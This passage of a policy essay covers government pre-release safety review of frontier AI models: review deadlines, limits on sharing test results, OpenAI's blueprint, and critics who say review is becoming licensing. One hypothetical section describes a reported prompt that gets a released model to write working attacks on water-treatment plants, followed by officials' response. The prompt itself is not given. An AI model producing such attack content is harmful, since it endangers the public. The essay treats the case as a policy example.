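A developer can't plan a launch around a review with no end date. Under the fourth clause, reviewers would have a fixed period, starting when the developer had handed over everything on a published list. If they ran out of time, they could extend it once, by ten days. After that, the developer could release the model with partial protection. Officials could reopen the case on any safety ground, but they would still have to give the developer notice and time for repairs.

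The public would sometimes get a model that nobody had finished testing. A developer could try to cause this by submitting during a busy week or holding back a document, so the review period should pause whenever the developer is late. Officials could give themselves more time by wrongly declaring a submission incomplete.

Extensions would have to be rare. Each day of delay costs the developer in the running example $5m, so a ten-day extension would cost it $50m. Its net gain from a fast review is only $5m, so even a 10% chance of an extension would cancel that gain.

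### Who could see the results

The framework is supposed to limit how the government uses and discloses what developers share, Axios reported. But it is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it allows test results to reach prosecutors or the officials who award contracts. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A legal briefing on Mondaq advises developers to find out who will receive their information before they take part.

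The fifth clause would let testers warn other agencies about a danger. Testers could not give results to officials seeking penalties for past conduct, officials choosing between bidders, or contractors that compete with the developer. Developers could then share their own worst findings at less risk.

The clause would leave some violations unpunished because only the testers would know about them. A developer might submit incriminating evidence to keep it from prosecutors. The clause should therefore protect only the test results, leaving prosecutors free to establish the same facts from other sources. Officials could still get around the rule through private conversations, which leave no record. Access logs would help with documents, but a specialist on loan from the NSA would still remember what the tests found.

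The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would exempt assessment reports from public-records requests but let the Attorney General see the full versions, and auditors could refer violations for enforcement. A compulsory scheme can allow such enforcement because it doesn't have to attract volunteers, though developers might still be less candid with their auditors.

### A flaw found on the third day

Suppose CAISI clears a model on these terms and the developer releases it on a Monday. On Thursday a competitor tells the Treasury Department that a certain prompt gets the model to write working attacks on water-treatment plants. The Treasury sends the report to CAISI, whose testers reproduce the attack by Friday morning and try the prompt on four comparable models.

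If the prompt works on all five models, officials give every developer the same notice. If it works only on the new model, they reopen that model's clearance because of the new evidence and give the developer 72 hours to fix the problem. The developer immediately blocks all questions about industrial control systems. This annoys some engineers but keeps the rest of the product running while the developer trains a narrower filter. On Monday, CAISI tests the filter and adds it to the clearance, and the model returns to full service.

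Whether officials should wait 72 hours depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the developer has no quick way to block the prompt, a shutdown would cost $5m a day, and an attack would cause $2 billion in damage. A three-day shutdown would cost $15m, so waiting is cheaper if the chance of an attack in those three days is below 0.75%. At 0.1%, the expected damage is $2m, and officials should allow time for a fix. If criminals are already using the prompt, the chance might be 10% and the expected damage $200m. Officials should then suspend the model at once, explain why in writing and lift the suspension when a fix passes testing.

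The developer could still lose its model for a while, but it would know what officials had to show and how to get the model back. In the running example, suppose the five clauses cut the chance of intervention from 20% to 10% and its cost from $300m to $120m. The expected loss would fall from $60m to $12m, and the $48m saving would cover the $40m cost of a fast review.

### Compulsory testing, with or without a veto

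OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, and it opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. Its plan for evaluations includes no promise that other agencies would leave an evaluated model alone.

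Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the blueprint, objected that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission is not really a gate, because publishing a warning doesn't stop a release and a lawsuit after a biological attack doesn't undo the attack. Khan was also concerned that developers would get permission automatically if CAISI missed the deadline, so the rule would bind them least when CAISI was most overworked. She suggested matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She accepted that there is a legitimate reason not to let a single government censor stand between a company and its product.

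Khan's extension is the safer default, but it can't make up for a lasting shortage of testers. If CAISI regularly needed extra time, developers would come to expect it as part of the normal delay.

Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, wants vetting to be compulsory and models that fail it to be barred from release. He points out that a developer can leave a voluntary framework at any time. Just Security also called the lack of compulsion the order's main flaw. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. He notes that the officials Amazon alerted in June had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and asks whether they would have acted the same way against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar to Fable.

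Compulsory vetting would reach a developer like Meta that had not signed an agreement, and the government would no longer need to make review attractive. But it would give officials more power over every model. Sexton acknowledges that government agencies can take years to decide, and that a future administration could use its authority over releases for reasons other than safety.

### Would a clearance become a license?

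Critics with very different politics say that voluntary review is already turning into licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has been voluntary in name only since the June export controls. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's "covered frontier model" label (Breaking Defense, 2026). In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the order's rejection of licensing but warned that review could still favor established companies and give future administrations too much leverage. The Cato Institute (2026) expects that an AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would punish companies that were out of political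 favor.

A formal clearance could make this worse even if no official required one, because insurers and business customers might demand one. OpenAI's blueprint would add official pressure by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. A startup waiting for CAISI to test its model could then lose customers to a larger competitor that already had clearance.

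The government could reduce this risk by opening review to every developer, publishing its criteria, and forbidding agencies from treating a missing clearance as evidence of danger. It couldn't stop private buyers from preferring cleared models, and if the tests were good, that preference would be reasonable.

Sexton answers the licensing objection by arguing that the White House already has a standing veto over AI models, which a formal process would limit. The Fable case supports this, since officials shut the model down without any clearance system. But a formal process limits that power only if a statute also stops officials from blocking models by informal means. Without such a statute, customers could come to expect a clearance, while the Commerce Department could still send a developer an "is informed" letter the day after it gets one.
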